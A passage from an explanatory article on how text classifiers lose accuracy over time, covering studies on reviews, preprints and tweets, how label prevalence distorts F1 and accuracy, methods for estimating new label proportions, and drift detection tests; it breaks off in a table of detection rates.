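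One of their tasks was to predict the star ratings of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, grouped into half-year periods. They calculated the mean squared error separately for each rating and averaged the five results, so that the many five-star reviews would not dominate. Most networks used the same RoBERTa embeddings, which stayed fixed during training. Recurrent networks process the words in order, Transformers relate all the words to one another, and the feed-forward networks average the embeddings. The "frozen" models are other pretrained language models with only a small final layer trained on the reviews.

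| Model | In-distribution error | Future error | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network | 0.680 | 0.797 | 0.116 |
| Small Transformer | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 |
| Medium recurrent network | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 |
| Small feed-forward network | 0.766 | 0.841 | 0.075 |
| Frozen DeBERTa-v3 | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 |
| Frozen ModernBERT | 1.022 | 1.086 | 0.064 |

The models that fitted their own period most closely tended to lose the most performance. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that these models learn how people phrase reviews at a particular time, and that such details go out of date first. Medina-Alias and Şimşek (2023), in *The Temporal Persistence of Generative Language Models in Sentiment Analysis*, found a similar effect within a single model. They fine-tuned the language model T5 on tweets from 2016. Training beyond the first few hundred steps made it worse on later tweets.

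DeBERTa-v3 decayed the least, but the small Transformer had a lower error on future reviews, so choosing a model by least decay would be a mistake. A model with a high initial error has less room to get worse. Holzinger and Colletti report that the ranking eventually reverses, and there are signs of this among models trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014. The small recurrent network's error rose from 0.790 to 1.073, while the largest feed-forward network's rose only from 0.836 to 0.972. Even then, a medium-sized Transformer had the lowest error both in that half-year and afterwards. With training data up to mid-2017, the small Transformer and the small recurrent network ranked first and second on both measures.

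For scientific preprints, the task was to assign papers from 2000 to 2025 to any of seven arXiv categories, four in physics and three in computer science. Most model families had an in-distribution macro AUC between 97.2 and 98.1 out of 100 and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points on later papers. Frozen DeBERTa-v3 lost 6.5 points and frozen ELECTRA lost 7.3, and these two also scored lowest on papers from their own training period. DeBERTa-v3 was the steadiest model on reviews but one of the least steady on preprints, so a model's rate of decay on one task is a poor guide to its rate on another.

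A 3-point loss is also larger than it looks. When AUC falls from 98 to 95, the chance that the classifier ranks a paper outside a category above one inside it more than doubles, from 2% to 5%.

Some of this loss occurs because later papers are harder to classify, not because the training data is old. A medium-sized Transformer trained on papers up to 2016 had an AUC of 98.7 on papers from 2016 and averaged 96.5 on later ones, 2.2 points lower. But the same kind of model trained on papers up to 2024 also reached only 96.5 on papers from 2024. If the score of a model with up-to-date training data fell evenly between those years, it would have averaged about 97.3 over the later period, and old training data would account for only about 0.8 of the 2.2 points. One likely reason later papers are harder to classify is the growth of AI research. A paper on AI is easy to tell from one on gravity but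 harder to tell from one on machine learning, and there are now many more machine learning papers.

### Losses by time gap, language and season

Alkhalifa and colleagues also summarise a drift matrix by averaging all the cells with the same gap between training and test years. A gap of +2, for example, covers training on 2014 and testing on 2016, and training on 2015 and testing on 2017. For their gender-equality tweets, even the best language model lost more than 10% on tweets from five years later and more than 15% on tweets from five years earlier. Losses were modest for the sentiment tweets, and performance on future book reviews was stable.

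There is very little data for the largest gaps between training and test years. In the gender-equality tweets, only one pair of years, 2014 and 2019, has a gap of +5. Large gaps are also possible only with the latest test years, so the curve mixes the effect of time with the difficulty of those years. This may partly explain why performance on book reviews is stable, if the later reviews were easier to classify. Holzinger and Colletti write that their similar "forgetting curves" separate temporal distance from the difficulty of any single period, but those curves have the same problem.

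Alkhalifa and colleagues also found that different classifiers lost performance at similar rates, so the best one on current data usually stayed the best. The Amazon models decayed at different rates, but their ranking also changed little, at least once they had a few years of training data. Both studies support choosing a classifier by its absolute score on later texts.

Classifiers also lose performance over time in languages other than English. Liu and colleagues divided Trustpilot reviews in English, French, German and Danish into four periods and used equal amounts of data from each. Classifiers trained on the first period performed more than 3% worse than those trained on the last in English, French and Danish. The differences between neighbouring periods were usually smaller. The comparison between languages is rough, because the Danish reviews covered eight years and the others four.

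Longer spans can produce much larger losses. In *Examining Temporality in Document Classification*, Huang and Paul (2018) trained logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights each word or phrase, on equal amounts of text from different periods. For sentences from the Republican and Democratic platforms of 1948 to 2016, F1 dropped by up to 40 points, and the loss grew with the distance between periods. For tweets about flu vaccination from 2013 to 2016, the average loss outside the training year was 4.9 points.

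Performance on Yelp restaurant reviews rose over time instead. Huang and Paul got an F1 of 0.829 when they trained and tested on reviews from 2006–08, and 0.902 when they did both on reviews from 2015–17. The amount of training data was the same, so they concluded that something about the reviews had made sentiment easier to detect. When this happens, anyone who tracks only a fixed classifier's score can miss the performance lost by using old training data.

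Huang and Paul also grouped documents by season, combining the same months of different years. On news about the US economy, F1 fell by around 10 points when the training and test seasons differed. The effect was weaker for music reviews and vaccine tweets, and almost absent for Yelp reviews. The drop for economic news may not be entirely seasonal, because only training and test articles from the same season came from the same months of the same years and could cover the same events in this way. Shared events would also explain why scores for economic news fell outside the training years but did not keep falling as the gap grew.

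### Why studies report such different losses

Some reported losses come from harder test sets. In the LongEval 2023 competition, T5 scored a macro F1 of 0.738 on tweets from 2016, 0.674 on tweets from 2018 and 0.697 on tweets from 2021. T5 was trained only on 2016 data, so these scores alone cannot show whether that data had gone out of date. Medina-Alias and Şimşek also prompted GPT-3 without giving it any labelled tweets, and it scored 0.706, 0.632 and 0.647 for the same years. GPT-3 lost slightly more than T5 in both later years despite having no 2016 training set, so the later tweets were probably harder to classify.

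How much performance a classifier loses depends more on the task than on the type of text. Words like "terrible" and "delicious" express much the same opinion from year to year, which helps explain why review classifiers often lose little performance. Predicting party affiliation or news publisher depends more on who and what is in the news. Performance on the publisher task fell 35.8 points in about six years, and label drift cannot be the cause because the task had equal label proportions in every period.

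Some labels also have more stable definitions than others. A name in a tweet still refers to a person or a place years later, and Agarwal and Nenkova chose tasks where the correct answer does not depend on the date. The positions of American parties have changed, so a sentence from one party's old platform might fit the other's new one, which is a case of concept drift. Alkhalifa and colleagues labelled the gender-equality tweets by their hashtags, so labels can also change if opponents start using a supporters' hashtag, because tweets with the same message can then receive a different label.

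An overall score can also hide a loss that affects only one label. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested a detector of AI-generated text trained on data from 2010. The detector gradually became worse at recognising human writing from the years up to 2020, while its predictions for AI-generated text stayed fairly stable. Measuring only the share of AI-generated texts it caught would have shown little loss.

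Finally, a loss of the same number of points means different things on different metrics. Holzinger and Colletti report a loss of about 3 points of AUC for their preprint classifiers and cite a drop of roughly 20% on a related arXiv task in Wild-Time, an earlier benchmark. A classifier can keep most of its ranking ability, and so most of its AUC, while its old threshold produces many more wrong labels. Agarwal and Nenkova's main score for reviews, F1 for the negative class, also depends on how common that class is.

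## Telling a worse classifier from a changed mix of labels

Many of these experiments report F1, which can fall simply because a label has become rarer. Take the abuse filter with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and suppose that abuse drops from 20% to 5% of posts after an election. The filter still catches 80% of the abusive posts and still lets 90% of the harmless ones through. Its decisions on 1,000 posts are now:

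| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Some of its scores change a lot and others not at all.

| Score | 20% abusive | 5% abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 0.880 | 0.895 |
| Precision | 0.667 | 0.296 |
| F1 for abuse | 0.727 | 0.432 |
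| Macro F1 | 0.825 | 0.687 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.884 | 0.917 |

The filter would seem to have got much worse if judged by F1, but to have improved if judged by accuracy or weighted F1.

Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the shares of abusive and harmless posts. As abuse becomes rarer, accuracy moves towards specificity. Specificity is higher than recall here, so accuracy rises. If recall were higher, accuracy would fall.

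Precision falls because true positives come from abusive posts and false positives from harmless ones. The filter now has 40 true positives instead of 160, but 95 false positives instead of 80. With recall R, specificity S and prevalence π, the odds that a flagged post is abusive are:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] · [R / (1 − S)]

These odds drop from 0.25 × 8 = 2 to (1/19) × 8 = 0.42. F1 falls too, because it combines the lower precision with an unchanged recall. A filter with a specificity of 1 would have no false positives, so its precision and F1 would not depend on prevalence.

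The lower F1 still matters to moderators, who now find that 70% of the flagged posts they read are harmless, up from a third, and who may want a higher threshold. But F1 alone is poor evidence that the filter's word weights have gone out of date.

### Scores that do not depend on prevalence

Under the label shift assumption, recall and specificity stay the same whatever happens to prevalence. Let f(x) be 1 if the filter flags text x and 0 if it does not. Then:

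R = Σ f(x) · P(x | abusive)

S = Σ [1 − f(x)] · P(x | harmless)

Each sum runs over all possible texts, and neither contains π. The label shift assumption keeps P(x | abusive) and P(x | harmless) constant, and f stays the same until somebody changes the filter, so R and S cannot change. Of N posts, πN are abusive, and the filter catches πNR of those on average. Dividing the number caught by the number of abusive posts cancels πN and leaves R. In precision, πN does not cancel, because the denominator adds counts from both labels.

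AUC with two labels is also independent of prevalence. It is the probability that a random abusive post scores higher than a random harmless one, and the assumption keeps the distribution of posts within each label constant. The area under the precision–recall curve, another common summary, depends on prevalence because precision does.

Recall pooled over several periods can again depend on prevalence. Suppose the filter catches 160 of 200 abusive posts in January and 30 of 50 in February. Recall has fallen from 0.80 to 0.60, but the pooled figure is 190/250, or 0.76, because January had more abusive posts. Prati and de Faria point out this problem in scores that average over recent data. They propose keeping a separate memory for each label, so that recall is always computed from the same number of recent abusive posts, however long they took to arrive.

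### Macro F1 and imbalanced labels

Researchers often choose macro F1 for imbalanced labels because it weights every label equally, which stops the common labels from dominating the average. But each label's F1 still depends on prevalence, so the abuse filter's macro F1 falls by 0.138 even though the filter has not changed.

Opitz tests metrics by multiplying the number of documents under each label by its own constant, while keeping the proportions of correct and wrong decisions within each label. A metric is prevalence-invariant if its value doesn't change. Macro recall, the unweighted mean of the labels' recalls, passes. With two labels, it is the same as balanced accuracy. Accuracy, macro precision, weighted F1 and both versions of macro F1 fail. Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient also fail, even though they adjust for chance agreement, and the filter's kappa falls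 from 0.65 to 0.39.

Few researchers seem to choose a metric with this in mind. Opitz examined 42 papers on classification contests at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. Macro F1 was the most common metric, and about three quarters of the papers either gave no reason for their choice or used a stock phrase such as "as is standard".

The mix of labels can determine which of two classifiers looks better. In a 2017 SemEval contest on the sentiment of tweets, one system had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% for the three labels, and another had 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%. If half of the tweets had the first label and a quarter had each of the others, the first system would be more accurate, at 73.1% against 67.6%. If half had the second label instead, the second system would be more accurate, at 66.2% against 64.0%. Opitz recommends reporting each label's recall when there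 are few labels, because readers can then estimate accuracy for any label mix. They can also estimate a label's precision by multiplying its recall by its expected prevalence and dividing by the share of documents to which the classifier gives that label. Old precision figures can't be converted into new recalls in the same way.

### More than two labels

With several labels, the rows of the confusion matrix stay constant. Each row gives the share of documents with one true label that the classifier assigns to each possible label. These shares are probabilities given the true label, so the proof for recall applies to all of them.

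Specificity is less reliable here. For a label A, researchers usually compute it by treating all other labels as a single group, "not A". Prati and de Faria give an example with three labels:

| True label | Assigned to A | Assigned to B | Assigned to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| C | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Suppose that 400 of 800 documents belong to class A, 200 to B and 200 to C. The classifier correctly assigns 300 documents to A and wrongly assigns another 50, all from C. If B then shrinks to 100 documents and C grows to 300, the same error rate on C produces 75 wrong assignments to A. Specificity for A falls from 0.875 to 0.8125, precision from 0.857 to 0.80 and F1 from 0.80 to 0.774, even though neither the classifier nor the prevalence of A has changed.

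Specificity for A changed because "not A" combines B and C, which the classifier mistakes for A at different rates, and the ratio of B to C changed. Specificity would have stayed the same if the ratio had stayed the same or the two error rates had been equal. This problem doesn't occur with only two labels, because "not A" is then a single label.

AUC also depends on the label mix when it compares each label with all the others. Macro averaging doesn't remove this sensitivity, because the mix affects the makeup of the group each label is compared with, according to *sklearn.metrics.roc auc score*, a documentation page for the Python machine learning library scikit-learn. Comparing labels two at a time and averaging all the pairs equally avoids this.

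The effect may matter for the preprint classifiers that Holzinger and Colletti scored with macro AUC. Suppose a classifier ranks a paper on AI above one on gravity 99% of the time, but above one on machine learning only 85% of the time. If gravity makes up 90% of the other papers and machine learning 10%, the AUC for AI is 0.976. If the shares become 40% and 60%, it falls to 0.906. These figures are invented, but the growth of machine learning would also lower a real AUC, even if the papers within each field stayed the same.

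### Splitting a change into two parts

When both the classifier's recall and the prevalence change, the formula for F1, 2πR / [π(1 + R) + (1 − π)(1 − S)], can show how much each contributed to the change in F1. Suppose abuse falls from 20% to 5% of posts as before, and the filter's recall falls from 0.80 to 0.50. F1 drops from 0.727 to 0.294, a loss of 0.433. We can split this loss between the two causes by changing one quantity in the formula at a time.

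| Changed first | Loss from lower recall | Loss from lower prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.201 | 0.232 |
| Prevalence | 0.138 | 0.295 |

The classifier accounts for 46% of the loss in one order and 32% in the other. Both splits are correct, because the loss from lower recall depends on the prevalence at which we measure it. Averaging the two is a reasonable convention, but publishing both is more honest when they differ this much.

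Prati and de Faria use derivatives instead, which suit a stream where everything changes gradually:

dF1/dt = (∂F1/∂R)(dR/dt) + (∂F1/∂S)(dS/dt) + (∂F1/∂π)(dπ/dt)

The first two terms are the classifier part and the last is the prevalence part. If D is the denominator in the formula for F1, the derivatives are:

∂F1/∂R = 2π[π + (1 − π)(1 − S)] / D²

∂F1/∂S = 2π(1 − π)R / D²

∂F1/∂π = 2R(1 − S) / D²

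For a change between two periods, the method evaluates the derivatives halfway between the old and new values. This is inaccurate for large changes because F1 is not a linear function of prevalence. When prevalence falls from 20% to 5% and nothing else changes, the method gives a loss of 0.246, but the true loss is 0.295. Splitting the change into three equal steps and adding up the results gives 0.287. To compare just two periods, substituting the values directly into the formula is easier and needs no approximation.

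Accuracy has an exact split for any number of labels. If Rₖ is the recall of label k and πₖ its prevalence, accuracy is the sum of πₖRₖ, and its change is:

Δaccuracy = Σ π̄ₖ ΔRₖ + Σ R̄ₖ Δπₖ

A bar over a symbol marks the average of its old and new values. For the filter whose recall fell to 0.50, the classifier part is 0.125 × (−0.30) = −0.0375, and the prevalence part is 0.65 × (−0.15) + 0.90 × 0.15 = +0.0375. The two cancel, so accuracy stays at 0.880 even though the filter now misses half of abusive posts instead of a fifth.

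With more than two labels, splitting a change in F1 into a part due to the classifier and a part due to the label mix can give the wrong result. In the three-label example, F1 for A falls by 0.026 because the mix of B and C changed. The method attributes the whole loss to the classifier because the prevalence of A is constant. Prati and de Faria therefore recommend working with the rows of the confusion matrix, which do not change in that example.

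*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the change in average loss differently, into covariate shift and "outcome shift". The covariate part is the change that new inputs would cause if each input kept its old expected loss. The outcome part is the change in expected loss for the same inputs. This split doesn't isolate label drift, which alters both P(X) and P(Y|X). Suppose all we know about a post is whether the filter flags it. When abuse falls from 20% to 5% and recall and specificity stay the same, the error rate falls from 12% to 10.5%. The covariate part is −2.9 percentage points and the outcome part is +1.4. It would be a mistake to read the outcome part as concept drift, since the correct label for each post hasn't changed.

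### Tests on simulated and real data

Prati and de Faria tested their approach on simulated streams, each repeated 200 times. In one stream, prevalence fell from 50% to 5% while recall and specificity stayed at 0.85. Average F1 dropped from 0.848 to 0.355, but accuracy barely changed. In another, the rule that determined the correct labels changed but the classifier did not. F1 dropped from 1.000 to 0.397, and specificity fell from 1.000 to 0.738.

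The F1 loss of 0.49 came from prevalence, but the loss of 0.60 reflects both a worse classifier and lower prevalence, because the new rule also reduced the share of positives from 32% to 8%. If prevalence had stayed at 32%, a specificity of 0.738 would have reduced F1 only to about 0.78, and the lower prevalence accounts for the rest of the fall. This split depends on the order in which the changes are applied. If prevalence changes first, the whole loss is attributed to the classifier, because a perfect classifier has an F1 of 1 at any prevalence. The two simulations still show that similar drops in F1 can have different causes, which can be distinguished by comparing specificity.

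The distinction also matters for automatic alarms, because many drift detectors monitor the overall error rate, which changes with prevalence whenever recall and specificity differ. For a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, a change in prevalence raised the false alarm rate of one standard detector by up to 70 percentage points. Detectors that tracked recall and specificity separately had practically no extra false alarms. In another simulation, a marked change in F1 set off an alarm, and the split into two parts was used to diagnose the cause. With a medium-length memory, this method correctly diagnosed 93% of the alarms caused by prevalence and 86% of those caused by a worse classifier.

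The researchers then used real data on electricity prices, flight delays, network traffic and forest cover, none of it text. They constructed the label shifts by picking a label at each step according to a chosen prevalence and then drawing a random record with that label, which makes the label shift assumption true by design. When prevalence fell to a fifth of its former value in the electricity data, the method attributed a loss of 0.149 to this change, close to the true 0.156. This confirms that the split works when its assumption holds, but the experiment didn't test whether the assumption holds for ageing text.

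In the electricity data, where prevalence changed naturally, the F1 and accuracy of a fixed classifier had correlations of 0.55 and 0.45 with prevalence. The correlations for recall and specificity were 0.11 and 0.12, within the range expected by chance.

The detectors did much worse when the program kept each label's records in their original order, which preserved their real changes over time. Even without any constructed shift, they raised false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on the electricity and flight data. Prati and de Faria attribute this partly to similarities between neighbouring records and partly to real change within the labels. Text collected over time will probably cause the same problem, since its vocabulary also drifts within labels.

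### Keeping the label mix constant

Researchers can also design an experiment so that label drift cannot affect the result. Testing old and new classifiers on the same documents exposes both to the same label prevalence, but their training sets may still have different label mixes. A filter trained when abuse was common, for example, tends to flag too many posts.

Matching the label proportions in the training and test sets removes both problems. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* used the same label proportions in every period for its news publisher task, so the large loss on that task must come from changes in the articles. The paper did not match label proportions for its party affiliation task, and some of the loss there may be due to the reversed label mix. Matching only the number of documents is not enough. Liu and colleagues used the same number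 of Trustpilot reviews from each period, and chose macro F1 and AUC because the ratings were imbalanced, but a shift in ratings could still have affected the scores.

Undersampling is a simple way to match proportions but wastes data. To restore a 20% share of abuse in the new sample of 50 abusive and 950 harmless posts, we would have to discard 750 harmless ones. Reweighting the test set keeps every document. Each one counts with a weight:

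weight = label's share in the reference mix / label's share in the test set

With a reference mix of 20% abuse, each abusive post counts as 0.20/0.05 = 4 posts and each harmless one as 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84. The weighted counts are 160, 40, 80 and 720, the same as before the election, so F1 is again 0.727. Opitz uses equal shares as the reference, which turns accuracy into macro recall and weighted F1 into macro F1. With equal shares, the filter's F1 for abuse would be 0.842 both before and after the election. Because the choice of reference changes the score, an evaluation should use the same reference for every year and state it with the results.

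Holzinger and Colletti's balanced error for Amazon reviews averages errors within each star rating, so a rise in five-star reviews cannot by itself change it. They also weighted the training examples by the inverse of each rating's frequency, to stop the models from neglecting rare low ratings. The models' worse performance on later reviews is therefore better evidence of changing text than a similar rise in ordinary mean squared error would be.

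### A matched comparison on hate speech

Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, measured how the benefit of newer training data changes when that data has the same label mix as the older data. They fine-tuned ten language models, most pretrained on tweets, for five Twitter tasks.

For each task, they trained two versions of every model. The first was trained only on tweets from before the test period. For the second, they split the test tweets into four parts, mixed three of them with the older tweets, and drew a random training set of the original size from this pool. They tested both versions on the remaining part and repeated this for all four parts, with three random draws each time. Because both versions were tested on the same tweets, the difference in their scores cannot come from how common each label was in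 the test set.

On average, the versions trained only on older tweets scored 4.5 points lower for hate speech, 2.4 lower for finding names, 1.7 lower for deciding what a name refers to, and 0.8 lower for topics, but 0.1 higher for sentiment. Recent pretraining was not a substitute for recent labels. Models pretrained on text from the test period gained about as much from the newer labelled tweets as other models did on the two name tasks, and gained more on topics.

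The label mix was similar in both training sets for every task except hate speech, so label drift probably doesn't explain the losses on names. The older hate speech training set had a smaller share of hateful tweets than the newer one, so Ushio and Camacho-Collados undersampled the newer set until the proportions matched. The table shows the relative gain in accuracy from newer training data, with the models grouped by size.

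| Models | Original label mix | Matched label mix |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5.20% | 3.06% |
| Three large models | 4.59% | 0.21% |
| Other seven | 5.46% | 4.28% |

At face value, differences in the label mix explain about 41% of the gain, but that figure is probably too high because undersampling also made the newer training set smaller than the older one. For example, if 35% of the 2,318 newer training tweets were hateful, compared with 25% of the older ones, matching the proportions would mean removing 309 hateful tweets. That is 13% of the newer training set but 38% of its hateful examples. Many of the removed tweets would come from the test period and contain the new names and topics the model needed to learn.

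The results by model size fit this explanation. After matching, the gain nearly disappeared for the three large models but fell by only about a fifth for the others. Large models can be unstable when fine-tuned on small datasets, so losing examples may have hurt them more. However, three models are too few to confirm this, and results after matching varied widely, from a loss of 0.95% to a gain of 5.52%. Matching increased the gain for one model. A fairer test would reduce both training sets to the same size and the same label mix.

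The time scale also limits what this experiment can show about drift over years. The older tweets run from September 2013 to 3 March 2015, and the test tweets cover only the next eleven days. Many of these are about *My Kitchen Rules*, a cooking show whose contestants attracted abuse. The newer training tweets came from the same few days and were often about the same episodes, so they gave the classifier much the same advantage as a random split would.

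Ushio and Camacho-Collados also looked for test tweets that, in all three draws, every model misclassified when trained on older data and classified correctly when trained on newer data. They found 15 for hate speech, including attacks on the contestant Kat. This suggests that the models needed training tweets about the show. But the count used the original label mix, so some of these tweets may have been borderline cases that a model flagged only because its newer training data had more hateful examples.

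### What a change in recall can and cannot show

If F1 falls while recall and specificity stay the same, a change in prevalence is a good explanation. If recall falls, a change in prevalence alone cannot explain the drop under the label shift assumption, but the cause may be something other than new wording that the classifier hasn't learned.

In the earlier example of an election campaign with 150 insults against candidates and 50 racist posts, suppose the filter caught 135 of the insults and 25 of the racist posts. Its recall was 160/200, or 0.80. After the election the insults stop, and the filter catches 25 of 50 racist posts, so its recall falls to 0.50. The split described above would attribute this fall to the classifier, although the classifier handles each kind of abuse as before. Labelling insults and racist abuse separately would show that the mix of abuse had changed.

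Vocabulary drift changes recall and specificity more directly, because new words under a label alter P(X|Y). Concept drift or a change in how people annotate posts can also change both measures. Reweighting the test set cannot remove any of these effects, because it changes how much each label counts but not which texts have that label.

Recall is also noisy for rare labels. With n abusive posts, its standard error is:

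√(R(1 − R) / n)

For a recall of 0.80, the standard error is 0.028 with 200 abusive posts and 0.057 with 50. A sample of 1,000 posts after the election contains only about 50 abusive ones, so the 95% margin of error is about 11 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 246 abusive posts, which means labelling roughly 4,900 posts at 5% prevalence or 24,600 at 1%. Balanced accuracy has the same problem. At 5% prevalence its standard error is about 0.029, three times that of ordinary accuracy, so although it is unaffected by label drift, it needs more labelled data to detect a real decline. In Prati and de Faria's simulations, the chance of detecting a 20-point fall in recall was 19% with about 25 positive examples after the change and 85% with about 250.

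A rare label may be missing from a test period, which leaves its recall undefined (0/0). If each post independently has a 1% chance of carrying the label, this happens in about 13% of samples of 200 posts, and more often if such posts come in bursts. Some software then records a recall of zero. If two labels have recalls of 1 and 2/3 and a third has an undefined recall, macro recall is 0.83 when the third is left out and 0.56 when it is counted as zero. A chart that uses zeros would therefore show a sudden drop in performance in a month that simply had no posts with that label.

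## Detecting drift before new labels arrive

Computing recall or specificity requires labelled documents, and labels for recent documents often come late or not at all. For example, a newspaper may take weeks to settle appeals against rejected comments, and its moderators may check only the comments that a filter flagged. Until labels arrive, the operator has only the new texts and the classifier's outputs. These are enough to estimate the new label proportions under the label shift assumption. Without that assumption, they can show that something has changed, but not whether the classifier has become less accurate.

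### Correcting a count of predictions

The simplest estimate of how common abuse has become is the share of posts that the filter flags. With prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F (one minus specificity), that share is:

flag rate = πR + (1 − π)F

The abuse filter has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, so it flags 24% of posts when 20% are abusive. When only 5% are abusive it still flags 13.5%, which is 2.7 times the true share, because most flagged posts are now false positives. Solving the equation for π removes this bias:

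π = (flag rate − F) / (R − F) = (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05

The correction magnifies sampling noise because it divides any error in the flag rate by 0.70. With 1,000 new posts, the 95% margin around the 5% estimate is about 3 points, even if R and F are exactly right. Collecting more posts shrinks that margin but not the error in F. If the operator measured F on 800 harmless posts, the error in F alone adds a margin of nearly 3 points. The estimate can also be negative, as when a flag rate of 9% gives −1.4%.

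Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, trace this estimator back to epidemiology in the 1960s and analyse it for any number of labels. Let cᵢⱼ be the share of documents with true label j that the classifier assigns to label i. The share of new documents assigned to label i is then:

qᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ πⱼ

Each label has one such equation, and solving them together gives the new proportions. An example is the three-label classifier that puts a quarter of A's documents under B, a quarter of B's under C and a quarter of C's under A. If 800 new documents consist of 400 of A, 100 of B and 300 of C, it assigns 375 to A, 175 to B and 250 to C. Counting predictions overstates B by 75%, but solving the three equations recovers the true numbers.

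The method needs the label shift assumption, training examples of every label that occurs in the new data, and a confusion matrix that is invertible. With two labels, invertible just means that R and F differ. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor one makes the estimates noisier. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability and enough labelled documents:

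squared error ≤ (C / σ²) · (‖w‖² ln n / n + k ln m / m)

Here the error is in w, the list of ratios of each label's new share to its old share. In the formula, n is the number of labelled documents, m is the number of new documents, k is the number of labels and C is a constant. The confusion matrix's smallest singular value, σ, is zero when the classifier can't tell two labels apart at all. Merging such labels keeps the other estimates usable, but the merged labels' shares can't be estimated separately. The term ‖w‖² is large when a label that was rare in training has become common, so Lipton and colleagues recommend labelling equal numbers of documents per label when there is a choice.

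### Estimating proportions from scores

Saerens and colleagues' method for unknown proportions uses the classifier's scores instead of its decisions. It starts with the training prevalence, applies the prior correction to every new score, and takes the average corrected score as its new estimate of prevalence. It then corrects the original scores with that estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. This is a case of expectation–maximisation (EM), a procedure for finding the parameters that make the observed data most likely.

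Suppose the abuse filter gives only two scores, 0.667 for flagged posts and 0.053 for the rest, which match the shares of abusive posts in those groups in the training data. After the election, EM's successive estimates of the share of abusive posts are 13.6%, 10.4% and 8.7%, slowly approaching 5%. With only two scores, EM eventually gives the same answer as the confusion matrix. A full range of scores provides more information, but those scores have to be calibrated.

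Saerens and colleagues compared both methods on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the EM estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true share gave. The confusion-matrix estimate was probably too high because the researchers measured error rates on the training examples, where a classifier makes fewer mistakes. If somebody did this with the abuse filter and got R = 0.90 and F = 0.05, the estimate after the election would be 10% instead of 5%. Measuring R and F on held-out documents, as Lipton and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

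EM can also test whether the proportions have changed at all, by comparing how likely the new data are under the old and the estimated proportions. In the same experiment, the test was significant in all ten runs for every changed mix, and in none when the mix matched training. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) adds a prior distribution over the label proportions and a version that updates the estimate as documents arrive.

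### What vocabulary drift does to the estimates

Suppose that abuse stays at 20% of posts, but new insults reduce the filter's recall from 0.80 to 0.50. The flag rate falls to 18%, and the correction gives an estimated prevalence of 11.4%. The operator would conclude that abuse had nearly halved, when the filter was missing more of it. Using this estimate to adjust the scores would make the filter miss even more abuse, because it has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.50 to about 0.66. New wording in harmless posts causes the opposite error. If abuse is at 5% and the false positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the estimate is 11.8%.

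The two changes can also cancel out. If abuse rises from 20% to 35% of posts while recall falls to 0.50, the filter still flags 24% of posts. A chart of flag rates would not show that the share of posts that are abusive and get through has risen from 4% to 17.5%.

EM is vulnerable for a similar reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) cites a result that EM minimises the KL divergence between the distribution of the new inputs and an approximation to it, which here is a mixture of the old abusive and harmless texts. EM therefore finds the mixture that fits best, even when the new texts don't resemble any mixture of the old ones.

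Some changes in wording bias the confusion-matrix method but not EM. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) shows that EM still finds the true proportions when the ratio P(x|abusive)/P(x|harmless) stays the same for every text. Suppose posts about football go from 10% to 20% of both abusive and harmless posts, and the filter is bad at recognising football abuse. Its overall recall falls, which biases the confusion-matrix estimate. But the ratio for each post stays the same, so EM with calibrated scores isn't biased.

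Lipton and colleagues suggest a way to check the label shift assumption. The operator reweights the old labelled documents to match the estimated label mix, then tests whether they still differ from the new documents by more than chance would explain. In the example where insults against candidates stopped and racist abuse continued, no reweighting of "abusive" and "harmless" could make the old posts match the new ones. A difference is therefore a reason to distrust the estimate. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the assumption holds, because the sample may be too small to reveal one.

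### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of documents could plausibly come from the same distribution. For a single number per document, such as the classifier's score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a common choice. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max over s of |share of old scores ≤ s − share of new scores ≤ s|

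Embeddings contain hundreds of numbers per document. One option is to run a KS test on each number and apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 768 numbers and a significance level of 0.05, this method signals drift if at least one p-value is below 0.000065. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) found this combination very suitable for detecting shifts in the average, on data that was not text.

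Another option is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses all the numbers at once:

MMD² = mean similarity within the old texts + mean similarity within the new texts − 2 × mean similarity between old and new

With a suitable measure of similarity, MMD can detect changes that leave the average embedding where it was.

A third approach is to train a domain classifier to tell old texts from new, using half of the texts from each period, and test it on the other half. If its test accuracy is significantly above 50%, the texts have changed. The classifier also ranks documents by how typical they are of the new period, so the operator can see what is new by reading the top-ranked ones.

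In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests on two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They simulated shifts through changes such as adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one label, and recorded how often each test detected them. The table shows the detection rate averaged over all the shifts.

| Input to the test | Test | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
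|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's scores | KS, Bonferroni | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
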